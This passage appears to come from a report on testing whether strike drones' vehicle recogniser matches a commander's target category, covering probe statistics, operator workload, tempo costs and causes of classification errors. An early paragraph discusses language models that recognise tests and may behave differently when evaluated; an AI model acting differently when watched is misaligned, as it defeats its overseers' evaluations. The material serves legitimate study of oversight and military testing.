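Tests on similar but invented situations may also be a poor guide. Blandfort and Pawar used software to write new scenarios resembling those in the original tests, then measured how language models behaved in them. The correlation with behaviour in the original tests averaged only 0.14, although it reached 0.56 for one of the nine tests. Language models' behaviour may well vary more than an image recogniser's scores, but the result is still a reason to use footage from the valley instead of footage of a generic road.

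A system might also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. This seems unlikely to matter for a fixed recogniser that takes only pictures as input, unless edited pictures have some mark that real ones lack. A language model that interprets orders takes in more context, and a word such as "exercise" in its instructions could affect what it does. Karvonen and colleagues note that Anthropic's reports on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Mythos 5 describe searching the models' internal workings for signs that they recognised a test without saying so. There is no known ground truth for checking the results of such searches.

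None of the studies above measured whether a model that recognises a test behaves differently in a preview than on a mission. The staff can check for part of this effect by running another preview that gives the language model the same order and the same lorry, with and without the word "exercise". Different results would be a clear warning. If the results are the same, the model might still have picked up on another sign of a test that the staff didn't think to remove, such as the lack of live radio traffic.

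## How much mismatch a set of probes can reveal

If the commander and the drones agree on 20 probes, their categories may match, or the staff may have picked 20 easy vehicles. The agreement is evidence of a match, but its strength depends on how the staff chose the vehicles. If they chose at random, they can calculate that strength.

Let m be the share of vehicles on the road that the commander and the drones would classify differently. One vehicle drawn at random shows no mismatch with probability 1 − m, and n vehicles drawn independently all show none with probability (1 − m)ⁿ. The chance that at least one of them exposes a mismatch is therefore

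1 − (1 − m)ⁿ

| Share of traffic affected | 10 probes | 20 probes | 60 probes | Probes needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | 88% | over 99% | 29 |
| 5% | 40% | 64% | 95% | 59 |
| 2% | 18% | 33% | 70% | 149 |
| 1% | 10% | 18% | 45% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 1% | 2% | 6% | 2,995 |

On the invented day in the valley, the drones misclassified 16 of 100 lorries. Twenty probes drawn at random from similar traffic would expose at least one mismatch 97 percent of the time, but finding one doesn't reveal the others. If three of the 16 were relief lorries, the probes would include a misclassified relief lorry only 46 percent of the time.

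Ivrissimtzis, Concannon and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers*, used the same formula to plan tests of software that estimates shoppers' ages. They treated it as a rule of thumb because it assumes independent trials with an equal chance of failure. The staff would learn little more from ten lorries in one convoy, filmed in the same light, than from one lorry, so they should draw probes from different hours and stretches of road.

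### What a clean result rules out

If all 20 probes agree, the mismatch could still be large. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) gives the exact upper limit U for a test with no errors, which solves

(1 − U)ⁿ = α

where α is the accepted chance that the limit is too low. With 20 probes and α at 5 percent, U is 13.9 percent. In other words, the drones could misclassify nearly one vehicle in seven and still have a 5 percent chance of a clean result. A quick approximation, the *rule of three*, divides three by the number of trials, which gives 15 percent here. Colombi, Beraha and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities*, trace the underlying warning to a 1983 article by Hanley and Lippman-Hand, who stressed that seeing no events does not justify concluding that the risk is zero.

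The limit holds only if the staff report the results of the test they planned. If the true mismatch is 5 percent, a batch of 20 probes will show no mismatches 36 percent of the time. Staff who drew a new batch after each failure, without changing anything, would have a 74 percent chance of getting a batch with no mismatches within three tries. Adjusting the threshold until every probe passes has a similar effect. Ivrissimtzis and colleagues deliberately set their threshold this way, and noted that it could make the software look more reliable than it is. The staff need fresh probes after any such adjustment.

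### When the commander overlooks a mismatch

The figures so far hold only if the commander notices every mismatch on the screen. If they notice only 80 percent, each random probe exposes a mismatch with probability 0.8m, and the chance that 20 probes expose at least one falls from 64 percent to 56 percent. Reaching 95 percent then takes 74 probes instead of 59. The 80 percent is an assumption, because nobody appears to have measured how often commanders notice mismatches.

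Research on visual search suggests that reviewers could miss more mismatches when mismatches are rare. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, Wolfe and colleagues found that people missed 7 percent of targets when half the images contained one, but 30 percent when only one image in a hundred did. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that found the same effect in radiologists and airport screeners, so training does not remove it. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that having two people search together did not help. Of seven remedies that Wolfe's group tried, only bursts of frequent targets with feedback increased detection, and they also increased false alarms.

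A commander might do much better than baggage screeners, because seeing that "in" and "out" differ is easier than spotting a weapon in an X-ray of a suitcase. But the more accurate the drones are, the fewer mismatches appear on the screen, and their rarity may make each one easier to overlook.

With a blind answer key, software finds the disagreements, and the chance of revealing the mismatch returns to 64 percent, provided the commander records the answers they would give on reflection. If the commander carelessly marks a relief lorry as "in" and the drones also accept it, the mismatch stays hidden.

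### Random vehicles or chosen ones

Relief lorries might make up 2 percent of traffic, and the drones might wrongly accept half of them. The mismatch then affects 1 percent of all vehicles, and 20 random probes find it 18 percent of the time. Five probes drawn from relief lorries alone find it 97 percent of the time, because the chance that all five are classified correctly is 0.5⁵, or about 3 percent.

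That comparison applies only if somebody thought of relief lorries. If the staff use 20 probes on four suspect groups, five on each, they will do better than with 20 random probes as long as there is more than a 19 percent chance that the right group is among the four. A staff with a good lawyer and a good intelligence officer can probably reach that chance for relief lorries, but perhaps not for a group as unusual as a travelling circus.

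Drawing probes only from the vehicles the drones accept makes wrong acceptances easier to find and needs no guesswork. If the drones accept 30 percent of the traffic, the wrongly accepted relief lorries make up one in 30 of the accepted vehicles, and twenty random probes from that group would include at least one of them 49 percent of the time. Such a sample can't reveal vehicles the drones wrongly reject.

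Software engineers have long debated whether to test inputs at random or to divide them into groups and test each group. Böhme (2018) recounts in *STADS* that Duran and Ntafos found only a slight advantage for groups. Hamlet and Taylor repeated the experiments under varied conditions and also found little difference. Weyuker and Jeng then showed that the result depends on how the faults are distributed among the groups.

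Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, worked out when each method works better for self-driving cars. If testers divide their tests equally among the groups and all the faults lie in one group, testing by group is better when that group's share of traffic is smaller than its share of the tests, and random testing is better when it is larger. With ten groups and two probes for each, the staff would catch the relief-lorry mismatch 75 percent of the time. But if the drones misclassified 5 percent of ordinary army lorries, which make up 40 percent of traffic, the two probes for that group would catch the fault only 10 percent of the time, while 20 random probes would catch it 33 percent of the time.

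A compromise is to give each group probes in proportion to its share of the traffic. *PSALM* (2025) reports that in conventional software testing this is provably at least as good as random sampling at finding faults, however the testers define the groups. The gain can be tiny. Eight probes for the army lorries would raise the 33 percent to only 34. The relief lorries' share would be less than half a probe, so a proportional set of 20 can't cover rare groups. The staff would do better to draw some probes at random and the rest from groups where a mistake would be worst.

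Targeted probes, like the unusual lorries in the exemplar query, can make the overall mismatch rate look too high. To estimate the rate for all traffic, the staff multiply each group's mismatch rate by its share of traffic and add up the results. If the drones misclassified three of five relief lorries, and such lorries made up 2 percent of traffic, that group would contribute 60 percent of 2 percent, or 1.2 percentage points. The accuracy of the estimate depends on how well the staff know each group's share of traffic.

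A rare mismatch can matter more than a common one. A commander may care more about a one-in-a-thousand strike on a hospital convoy than about missing one supply truck in 20, and random sampling does not account for that difference in importance. Zhao and colleagues warn, however, that clever tests may find faults so rare that fixing them hardly makes a car safer. They cite a study of IBM software in which over 60 percent of faults each caused a failure only once in 5,000 years of use, on average.

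### The chance of a new kind of mismatch

Once the staff know that the drones accept relief lorries, they can plan for it, but they still don't know how many other kinds of mismatch remain. A classic method from ecology, published by Good in 1953, estimates the chance that the next random probe will reveal a new kind by dividing the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of probes. If 100 random probes expose relief lorries five times, a farmer's lorry once and a milk tanker once, the estimated chance is two in 100.

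*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) develops an upper limit on this chance that remains valid however often testers look at it. An ordinary limit requires testers to fix the number of tests in advance, and can mislead if they stop as soon as the result looks good.

One test of the method used records of AI coding agents, whose failures had been sorted into 538 kinds. The chance that the next session would contain a new kind of failure began at about 15 percent and fell slowly. On average, the method needed 3,045 sessions to certify that this chance was below 10 percent. Supply trucks may go wrong in far fewer ways than coding agents, which would shorten the test, but a commander who has only an hour for testing is unlikely to get this kind of assurance.

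The commander can delegate some of this work. In one version, a less accurate automatic judge labelled every session and an accurate judge checked a random sample. The accurate judge then had to label only 896 sessions instead of 3,045, but the total number of sessions rose to 8,943. In the valley, a second officer could classify most of the footage and the commander could check part of it.

### Searching for a threshold

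Random probing takes many probes because the staff treat each one as separate from the rest. If they know something about how the drones' answers are related, they can learn much more from each picture.

The preview showed that the drones accept a covered army lorry and reject the same lorry without its cover. The answer changes at some point as the crew rolls the canvas back. To find that point, the staff can begin with a picture of a half-covered lorry. If the drones accept it, the change lies between half a cover and none, so the next picture shows a quarter. Each answer halves the remaining range, so after six pictures it is 1/64 of the original, or about nine centimetres on a six-metre load bed.

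The commander includes the lorry in the category however much canvas it has, so every army lorry on the wrong side of that point is an under-inclusion. A count from the footage would show how many there are, without the commander having to answer any of the six questions.

The method works only if the answer changes once. A partly rolled cover might look like a load of hay, so the drones could reject a half-covered lorry but accept one with a quarter of its cover. The search would find one change and miss the others. A few extra pictures at other points would help to check for this.

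It is less suited to finding a threshold in the commander's own category, such as how many crates of shells a truck carrying sacks of flour must also hold to count as a supply truck. People often reverse their answers on borderline cases, so the last few questions would produce a precise figure that might change if they were asked again a week later.

Most features of a lorry, such as a relief emblem, are either present or absent. Ten such features produce 2¹⁰, or 1,024, combinations, with no middle one to start from. If each feature always raised or lowered the score by the same amount, whatever the other features were, 11 pictures would be enough, one of the original lorry and ten that each change one feature. The scores of the other 1,013 combinations could be predicted by adding up the effects.

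Testing changes one at a time can miss how they interact, as the preview showed. Adding the separate effects of white paint and the emblem would have predicted a score of 0.71, just above the threshold, but the actual score with both was 0.41. Testing every pair of changes as well would take another 45 pictures and could still miss an effect that required three changes at once. The recogniser could classify all 1,024 pictures quickly, but the commander would have to decide the correct answer for each.

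### A short test with a proof

A mathematical result seems to offer much more. *Value Alignment Verification* (Brown, Schneider and colleagues, 2021) shows that, under certain assumptions, a person could give a robot something like a driving test, a few questions that would prove it shares the person's values.

In one example, a robot crosses a grid to reach a green square. The person gives the green square a value of 50, each white square −1 and each blue square, which represents water, −50. Two questions are enough to test whether the robot's preferences match the person's. One checks that the robot would rather finish at the green square than keep crossing white ones, and the other checks that it would rather cross white squares than blue ones.

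The test can be so short because the robot's behaviour depends on only three numbers. In general, Brown and colleagues write the value of a situation s as

R(s) = w · φ(s)

where φ(s) is a list of features and w is the weight given to each. If the robot prefers route B to route A, then

w′ · (Φ(B) − Φ(A)) > 0

where w′ is the robot's weights and Φ adds up the features along a route, counting later ones for less. Each answer rules out all the weights on one side of a boundary. The tester needs enough questions to leave only weights that would make the robot behave as the person wants.

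The proof covers tests that ask the robot for its weights, the value it places on particular situations, its estimates of future value, or its preferences between routes. The proof assumes that the robot always acts to get the most value according to its own weights, and that it uses the same features as the person.

Asking the robot only what it would do is a weaker test. Brown and colleagues proved that no finite number of observed actions can establish exact agreement if the tester knows nothing about how the robot chooses, because a robot acting at random could pick the right action every time. For such robots, they tested several methods of selecting informative situations. The best method was nearly always right in simple grid worlds, but its accuracy isn't guaranteed.

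Two test environments can provably verify approximate agreement across an infinite family of environments. That number is a little misleading because the tester designs both environments freely and sees everything the robot would do in each. In a driving simulation with a computer standing in for the human, one six-question test classified every robot correctly. A pilot with real people's preferences produced a test that was 72 percent accurate.

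The assumptions don't hold for the drones in several ways. The robot on the grid knows which squares are water, and its only error might be giving too little weight to avoiding them. A drone could weigh the protection of relief lorries exactly as the commander wants and still attack one after mistaking it for an army lorry. The commander and the recogniser also don't use the same features, because the commander's category depends on a lorry's load, which the camera can't see.

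Brown and colleagues call the shared features their biggest assumption, but they defend it. The features can be as complicated as a neural network's, and other researchers have built robots that detect when a person's instructions depend on a feature the robots lack and ask about it. That might help when a visual feature is missing, but not when canvas hides the relevant detail from the camera.

The staff also mostly get the weaker kind of answer, the classification of one picture. The recogniser is better than a random robot in that it normally gives the same answer to the same picture. But there are far too many possible pictures to try them all, and without a rule connecting them, correct answers on 20 don't guarantee a correct answer on the next. If the recogniser were a simple weighted sum of ten known features, the staff could work out its weights from the scores of 11 suitable pictures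 and prove a good deal about it, but the combined effect of paint and emblem suggests that it isn't.

### Errors away from the boundary

Probes are also more informative when they use pictures that the drones nearly classified the other way. *Structure of Classifier Boundaries* (Karr, Bowen and colleagues, 2026) gives figures on how many errors this can find, though its classifier sorted DNA, not vehicles. The classifier used Bayes' theorem to decide which of three viruses a 101-letter fragment came from. The fragments were simulated, so the researchers knew the right answers.

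A fragment counted as on the boundary if changing one letter could change the classifier's decision. Of 5,869 fragments, 1,791 were on the boundary, or about 31 percent. The classifier got 1,081 wrong, and 64.7 percent of those errors were on the boundary, compared with 22.8 percent of its correct decisions.

The classifier misclassified 39 percent of the fragments on the boundary and 9 percent of the others. Testers who picked fragments from the boundary would find about twice as many errors per probe as those who picked at random. But 382 errors, more than a third, were elsewhere, and testers who checked only the boundary would have missed all of them.

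These proportions may not hold for a recogniser of lorries, because a one-letter change to a fragment has no exact equivalent in a photograph. The drones might make many more confident errors or many fewer. But the general problem is the same as with the hired lorry full of shells, which scored 0.08.

Karr and colleagues also ran the classifier on DNA unlike the DNA it was built for, including random sequences and bacterial DNA. It assigned nearly all of the most unfamiliar material to one virus, and fewer fragments were on the boundary. Testing whether small changes to a fragment altered its classification would have made many of these decisions look secure. Similarly, if the drones meet a type of vehicle missing from their training photographs, they may wrongly reject every version of it by a wide margin.

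### What no set of probes covers

Some mismatches involve a distinction that neither the commander nor the engineers thought of. Enemy army lorries might carry prisoners of war, for example. A random probe could include such a lorry, but if the line of facts lists only "army lorry, covered, heading for the front", the commander will answer "in", the drones will classify it the same way, and the software will record a match. More probes of the same kind would add more false matches until somebody thought to include whether a lorry carries prisoners.

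The limit of 14 percent after 20 clean probes applies only to traffic like that in the sample. Li and colleagues point out that if the failure rate can change arbitrarily from one trial to the next, past trials provide no information about future ones. Their method can correct for a known change, such as twice as many relief lorries, by giving more weight to the results for those lorries, but it can't correct for snow if none of the footage shows any.

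An enemy that works out what the drones look for can change the traffic. In an earlier example, two of a haulier's 20 white vans carried shells. If the enemy notices that white vans get through, it may load the other 18, and what was a small under-inclusion will then let through most of its supplies. It could also put canvas covers on farm lorries to draw the drones' fire. Staff officers can guess at such tricks and test them in advance, but last week's footage won't show how often the enemy will use them.

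## What probing costs in tempo and operator workload

In military usage, *tempo* is the speed at which a force decides and acts, relative to events and to its opponent. Probing slows the tempo only if something has to wait for it, and how much it does so depends on who does the work and when, as well as on how long it takes. An hour of checking the night before a mission may mean only lost sleep, but if the commander spends five minutes answering probes after the drones have found a convoy, the convoy may escape.

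### Who does the work

| Part of the work | Who does it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing cases: finding pictures, collecting facts, making edits | Staff and intelligence officers | Before the mission |
| Answering the probes | Commander | Before the mission, if there is time |
| Resolving disagreements | Commander, with an engineer or a lawyer | Before the mission, if there is time |
| Repeating the check after the order changes | Commander and drone operators | Usually during the mission |

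The recogniser is fast, so human work accounts for nearly all the time spent on probing. Boundary cases take longer to prepare than exemplar queries because somebody has to think of each vehicle and find a picture of it from the right height. Counterfactual previews also need editing.

Studies of image labelling give some idea of how long this takes. A picture of a busy road, for example, needs a box around the lorry in question. *DeepBbox* (2019) cites median times of 7 to 35 seconds for drawing a box by hand, or 55 seconds including redrawing boxes that fail a check. *The Open Images Dataset V4* (2018) compares 25.5 seconds for drawing a box with 8.5 seconds when software proposed boxes and people only accepted or rejected them. At one box per picture, 80 pictures would take 34 minutes by drawing or just over 11 minutes by reviewing proposed boxes.

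A preview needs an exact outline of the lorry so that the editor can change it without changing the road. *Extreme clicking for efficient object annotation* (2017) reports that one data set combined five outlines of each object, which took 315 seconds in all, or about a minute per outline. Software such as SAM 3 could now draw most of these outlines. The slowest part is probably getting the facts about a lorry's owner and load, which may depend on an informant or a checkpoint and which nobody appears to have timed.

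### Seconds per probe

Suppose the order uses four categories and the commander answers 20 probes for each. At five seconds a probe, that takes 6 minutes 40 seconds. At the same pace, 59 random probes would take about five minutes and give a 95 percent chance of exposing a mismatch that affects 5 percent of traffic.

The five seconds is a guess, but researchers have timed similar tasks. In *We don't need no bounding-boxes* (2016), people took an average of 1.6 seconds to say yes or no to a box that software had drawn around an object, and 2.4 seconds for a more elaborate version. The people checking boxes for Open Images took 3.5 seconds once they were used to it. Searching takes longer. In an experiment at Wright-Patterson Air Force Base, twelve volunteers looked for a missile launcher in radar images that also showed other vehicles. Their correct answers took an average of 3.2 seconds in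 open ground and 8.4 seconds in the most cluttered scenes.

All these people were applying a category that someone else had already defined, but the commander has to decide what the category is. The commander also answers each probe twice, once from the photograph and once after reading the facts. If each answer takes 3.5 seconds and reading the facts, a line of about 20 words, takes five, a probe takes 12 seconds. This estimate is still partly a guess, and a hard case could take much longer.

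| Seconds per probe | Where the figure comes from | 80 probes | 59 probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | Yes-or-no check of a box | 2 min 8 s | 1 min 34 s |
| 3.5 | Check of a box for Open Images | 4 min 40 s | 3 min 27 s |
| 5 | First guess | 6 min 40 s | 4 min 55 s |
| 8.4 | Search of a cluttered radar image | 11 min 12 s | 8 min 16 s |
| 12 | Photograph, facts and two answers (partly assumed) | 16 min | 11 min 48 s |

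The fastest time, 1.6 seconds, is a poor goal for commanders answering probes. The people who worked at that speed made most of their errors on the task's boundary cases, which were boxes that only roughly covered the object. A set of probes contains many boundary cases, so a commander answering that quickly would probably misjudge important ones.

Look-alikes also seem to slow people down. *Effects of TEL Confusers on Operator Target Acquisition Performance with SAR Imagery* (See, Schneider and Kuperman, 1998) describes an experiment in which ten operators searched 1,560 simulated radar images for a missile launcher, sometimes with cargo trucks nearby. The operators were slower when two or three trucks were present, though no less accurate. Coarser images and more cluttered backgrounds slowed them too. The trucks may not have looked much like the launcher on radar, so closer look-alikes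 could have a larger effect.

The commander also has to resolve the disagreements. If the drones misclassify 16 percent of traffic, 80 random probes will produce about 13 of them. At a minute each, resolving them takes almost as long as answering the probes, although several may have the same cause. The whole check then takes the commander about half an hour, which is easy to find the evening before but almost impossible during a fight.

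### Commanding a hundred robots

Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023), in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, measured such a commander's workload. In November 2021, two people took turns commanding a swarm of ground robots and drones at Fort Campbell, in the last field exercise of DARPA's OFFSET programme. Over 12 shifts, sensors recorded signals such as the commander's heart rate, breathing and speech, and software turned them into a workload score every five seconds. A score of 60 or more counted as overload.

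Only 377 of the 12,181 usable scores, about 3 percent, reached the overload range. The busiest period was a 35-minute demonstration for visitors, in which the commander launched as many vehicles as possible. During it, the average score was 54.9 and 16 percent of scores were in the overload range. The longest continuous overload lasted 3 minutes 35 seconds and came shortly after the demonstration, while the commander was working out which vehicles were still active and which needed new batteries.

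Workload tended to rise while the commander was preparing new instructions, especially if they specified particular vehicles. New instructions also require new checks, so a commander who changed the drones' target category mid-mission would have to answer probes at one of the busiest moments.

The two commanders had worked on the project since 2017, so other people might have found the task harder. The sensors could not measure visual workload, so the researchers estimated it from a model, and stress seems to have inflated some of the scores. The swarm also had almost nothing to classify, because printed codes represented hostile forces, civilians and other objects, and each vehicle looked up the code in a table. The 3 percent figure therefore comes from a test in which categories were not in doubt, and answering probes would have raised it.

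*Multi-Agent Autonomy* (2021) describes a team in another DARPA programme whose robots explored underground and reported the objects they found to a single human supervisor. The team had planned for very little human involvement, but at the first event the supervisor noticed that the robots sometimes reported the wrong type of object or the wrong location. The supervisor's workload rose substantially as the fleet became larger and more complex. If nobody checks the categories before a mission, the supervisor may have to check them during it, with less time and no known correct answers to compare against.

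Taking a few drones away from an operator might not free much attention for probes. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) showed 34 people seven-second clips of simulated swarms of 4 to 24 drones. One drone vanished in each clip, and participants reported its colour and rated their workload. After a small reduction in swarm size, their workload tended to stay higher than if the swarm had been that size all along. After a large reduction, this effect disappeared and accuracy improved slightly. An operator who needs to answer probes might therefore do better to hand over most of the swarm than just two drones. But the participants only had to watch for a missing drone, and Hunt and colleagues noted that real operators would spend more of their time assigning tasks and dealing with new problems.

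### What extra information does to decisions

Showing the commander the system's score, or the stored picture that best matches a lorry, could speed up an answer or slow it down. Entin and Entin (1997) tested a similar aid in simulated target scenes. It marked likely targets and let people call up the closest match and a confidence rating for each. People were more accurate with the aid but took about 25 percent longer to decide, perhaps because they stopped to look up the details. A slowdown of that size would increase the commander's answering time from 16 minutes to 20.

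At Wright-Patterson, the aid saved no time and did not improve accuracy. The twelve volunteers searched 180 radar images both with and without four boxes marking likely targets. They were right 79 percent of the time in both conditions, and their correct answers took 5.5 seconds with the boxes and 5.4 without. Only their confidence rose, from 4.1 to 4.4 on a six-point scale. In the third of the images where no box marked a vehicle, the volunteers did worse than they did without boxes.

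These studies are old, and the volunteers were looking for known targets rather than checking a category. Still, they add to the case for hiding the system's score until the commander has answered. Showing it earlier could lengthen the session and make the commander more confident without improving accuracy. The score is more useful afterwards, when the commander and an engineer are working out why an answer differed.

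### The effort of answering questions

A commander might prefer to write a longer order and skip the probes. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023) compared similar approaches in a study of 388 people. Some participants wrote a paragraph about their preferences, such as which news articles they would like to read or when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread. Others answered questions from the language model GPT-4 or classified examples that it generated. Everyone had up to five minutes. GPT-4 then used their responses to predict how they would answer new cases.

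Participants found answering questions no more mentally demanding than writing, and often less so. GPT-4's predictions were better after yes-or-no questions than after written paragraphs in all three subject areas, although one area had too few participants to be sure. Everyone had the same five-minute limit, so the study doesn't show that questions are quicker, but it suggests that answering them may give a machine more information than writing for the same amount of time.

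People who wrote paragraphs also overestimated how much they had covered. On news articles, they rated their coverage at 5.3 out of 7 before seeing the test cases and 3.9 afterwards. In a task about email addresses, one participant wrote that an address should end in ".com" or "co.uk", then accepted one ending in ".edu". A commander who has carefully defined "supply truck" may similarly find that the definition doesn't settle whether an empty lorry counts.

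Like Co-DETECT, such questions could help to complete the answer key, but they don't test the recogniser.

The form of the answer also affects how much effort it takes. Porfirio, Roberts and Hiatt (2025), in *Uncertainty Expression for Human-Robot Task Communication*, asked 28 staff of the US Naval Research Laboratory to tell a robot where it might find an umbrella and a bag. Ranking the likely places took 109 seconds on average, while giving each place an exact probability took 152. Participants rated the mental demand of ranking at 2.57 out of 7 and of exact probabilities at 3.25. When the researchers converted the exact probabilities to rankings, these were not significantly more accurate than the rankings participants gave directly. The commander should probably answer "in", "out" or "undecided" instead of giving a 70 percent probability that a lorry is a supply truck.

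### When another probe is worth the delay

It makes sense to run another batch of probes as long as

p × d × L > c × t

where p is the chance that a mismatch exists, d is the chance that the batch would find it, L is the loss that finding it would avoid, c is the cost of a minute's delay and t is the number of minutes the batch takes. L counts only what the commander could still prevent. If the drones have already left and nobody can recall or redirect them, L is zero.

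The commander needs a common unit to compare the two sides. In this invented example, letting a supply truck through counts as a loss of one point, and striking a relief lorry counts as a loss of 50. Some commanders would refuse to put a number on striking the lorry, and an unlawful attack is unacceptable whatever its score. The rule only helps to decide how long to keep checking.

Suppose the staff planning a mission for the next day think there is a 30 percent chance that the drones wrongly accept half of all relief lorries as targets. Two relief lorries use the road each day, so this mismatch would cause one wrongful strike on average, a loss of 50 points. Five probes of relief lorries would have a 97 percent chance of finding the mismatch if it exists, so they are worth 0.3 × 0.97 × 50, or about 14.5 points. The probes take a minute in total, which the commander might value at 0.1 points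 the evening before a mission, so the staff should run them.

If all five probes agree, the chance that the mismatch exists falls to

p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

which is 1.3 percent. A second batch is then worth about 0.6 points, still more than the minute costs. After another clean result, a third batch would be worth only 0.02 points. The commander should stop there and test another kind of vehicle.

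Suppose the drones are already over the valley when the commander gives them a new category. An enemy convoy is driving out of reach at two lorries a minute, so each minute's delay loses two points. The new task will last half an hour. If two relief lorries pass in a ten-hour day, an average of 0.1 will pass in that time, so the expected loss from the mismatch is only 2.5 points. Five probes are worth 0.7 points, but the delay from running them would lose two. On these figures, the commander should not stop to run them.

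The answer changes if the commander knows that four relief lorries are on the road. The mismatch would then cause two wrongful strikes on average, or 100 points, so the same five probes are worth 29 points and should be run even if finding the pictures takes another five minutes. The case is less clear if there is no relief convoy but nobody has ever tested the new category. If the chance of a mismatch is 90 percent instead of 30, the probes are worth 2.2 points and running them loses two, a difference too small to settle the decision when the estimates are guesses.

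Any estimate of the harm from delay should include whatever the commander fails to notice while looking at pictures. For some systems, that harm is so great that probing has to happen long before the mission. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute to decide, and five probes at 12 seconds each would have taken all of it.

Li and colleagues described a similar trade-off. They looked for the method that minimises

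α × C + β × A

where C is the effort of specifying a task, A is how far the machine's choices differ from the person's, and α and β set the importance of each. Their example of A counts every disagreement alike, which would treat a missed supply truck and a strike on a relief lorry as equally bad. In practice, they fixed the time at five minutes and compared how well each method did. A commander in contact with the enemy could do the same by allowing two minutes for probes and starting with the most dangerous cases, without having to put a price on anything.

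### Saving the commander's time

Doing the work in advance saves the most time. The OFFSET team wrote mission plans before each deployment and tested them in simulation. In an article from Oregon State University, Adams compared the commander to a quarterback who picks a play and makes small adjustments. A force could build a library of tested categories in the same way. If a 16-minute set of probes serves ten missions, it averages 1.6 minutes per mission.

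A library of tested categories helps only if one of them matches what the commander means. A commander in a hurry may pick "military lorry" because somebody has already tested it, when "any lorry carrying supplies to the enemy" would match the intention better. The check then shows that the drones recognise military lorries, but the chosen category does not fully match the commander's intention. Earlier results also go out of date when the software or the traffic changes.

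Delegation can save the commander almost as much time. A second officer could answer all 80 probes, leaving the commander to answer the 13 or so where the officer's answer differs from the drones', plus ten chosen at random from the rest. At 12 seconds each, those 23 probes take 4 minutes 36 seconds instead of 16 minutes. The risk is that the officer's and the drones' answers match on something the commander would reject, such as counting empty lorries. If there were three such cases among the 67 matching answers, a random ten would include at least one of them only about 39 percent of the time.

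Software can take over some of the checking too. Carion and colleagues more than doubled their labelling team's output by having AI models do the easier checks and people handle the hardest cases. But in a new setting, the model that checked for missed objects needed thousands of labels to check as well as people did. A staff with one afternoon of valley footage is unlikely to have that many, so people would still have to look for under-inclusions.

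The commander could also probe only categories that are new or where a mistake could do serious harm. Skipping two familiar, low-risk categories out of four halves the probing time. The commander might skip "enemy bridge-laying vehicle" in a valley with no civilian vehicles of that shape, but should still probe "supply truck", however often they have used it, because civilians drive similar lorries and the mix of vehicles changes from one road to the next.

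### When checking becomes a habit

A check that finds nothing for 30 missions is likely to become a formality. A commander who is tired, in a hurry, and remembers that the drones were right every other time may soon approve pictures without really looking at them. Such a check could be worse than none if it leads people further up the chain of command to relax their own precautions. Li and colleagues warned that interactive questioning could make people give too much weight to a model's predictions, though they did not test this. The volunteers at Wright-Patterson became more confident with an aid that did not make them more accurate.

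The blind answer key is a partial defence, because it gives the commander nothing to approve. But a careless commander can still mark everything that looks like an army lorry as "in". To catch this, the staff can plant a few probes with known answers, such as a farmer's lorry that the commander firmly marked "out" last month. Four planted probes add 48 seconds to the session. A commander who marks every lorry "in" will fail all four if the right answer to each is "out", and one who picks "in" or "out" at random has a one in 16 chance of getting them all right.

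Planted probes don't help if the commander answers carefully and then approves the disagreements without examining them. The staff could ask for a written ruling on each one, but writing "accept risk" can become automatic too. Running fewer checks would probably help more, because a commander who faces ten difficult cases before an unfamiliar mission has more reason to pay attention than one who faces 80 easy ones every morning. However, the staff will be slower to discover changes in categories they have stopped testing. No trial appears to have compared the two schedules with commanders, so a force that adopts either one should track how often its commanders fail the planted probes.

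## Deciding what to do with the result

The exemplar query with twelve lorries produced five disagreements, three of them over-inclusions and two under-inclusions. The commander can release the drones anyway, release them with restrictions, or withdraw the order. The choice depends partly on why the recogniser misclassified each of the five lorries, because a remedy for one cause may do nothing about another.

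### Finding the cause

*A Characterization of Prediction Errors* (Meek, 2016) divides the errors of classifiers that learn from labelled examples into four types and proves that there are no others.

- In a *mislabeling error*, somebody gave a training example the wrong label, for instance by filing a farmer's lorry under "supply truck".
- In a *representation error*, nothing the classifier could learn from its features would get every example right. The haulier's two white vans, one with shells and one with flour, are a case of this.
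- In a *learner error*, a classifier that gets every example right exists, but the training method did not choose it. Engineers sometimes accept such errors deliberately, because a simpler classifier may do better on new cases.
- In a *boundary error*, the classifier gets a new case wrong, but would get it and all the training examples right if somebody added the case to the training set and retrained.

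An engineer can test for a boundary error by adding the uncovered ration lorry to the training pictures, labelled "in", and retraining the recogniser. If the recogniser then classifies every picture correctly, the mistake was a boundary error. If it doesn't, the cause is one of the other three.

Software can't always distinguish a wrong label from a missing feature. Meek's example has two objects, one labelled 1 and the other 0. The second label may be wrong, or the objects may differ in a way that the features don't capture. A person has to decide which, so Meek proposed showing them the smallest set of examples that contains an error. For a classifier that copies the label of the most similar stored example, two examples are always enough. For some simple linear classifiers, the maximum is two more than the number of features, so ten features would require at most 12 examples. Meek gave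 no limit for neural networks. In the valley, the staff could compare the two white vans, see that both labels are right, and conclude that the recogniser lacks information about the load.

Meek's results are proofs, not experiments with people. They assume that a person who sees a wrong label can correct it, although Meek acknowledged that someone who is unclear about the category may not be able to. Commanders may also waver on borderline vehicles, so the staff should ask them again about any borderline disagreement before concluding that the recogniser is wrong.

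A unit in the field may have no engineer and no way to retrain the system, but it can still ask whether the distinction appears in the sensor data at all. The answer determines whether retraining is worth requesting.

### Matching the remedy to the cause

| Disagreement | Likely cause | First remedy to try | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncovered army lorry carrying rations, left out | Boundary error | Retrain with pictures of uncovered lorries | Other unusual loads that nobody has tried |
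| Relief lorry in drab paint, included | Boundary error if the emblem is visible, representation error if mud hides it | Keep the drones off the road when relief convoys use it | Relief lorries that travel at other times |
| Farmer's old army lorry, included | Representation error | Keep the drones away from the market road | Farmers on other roads |
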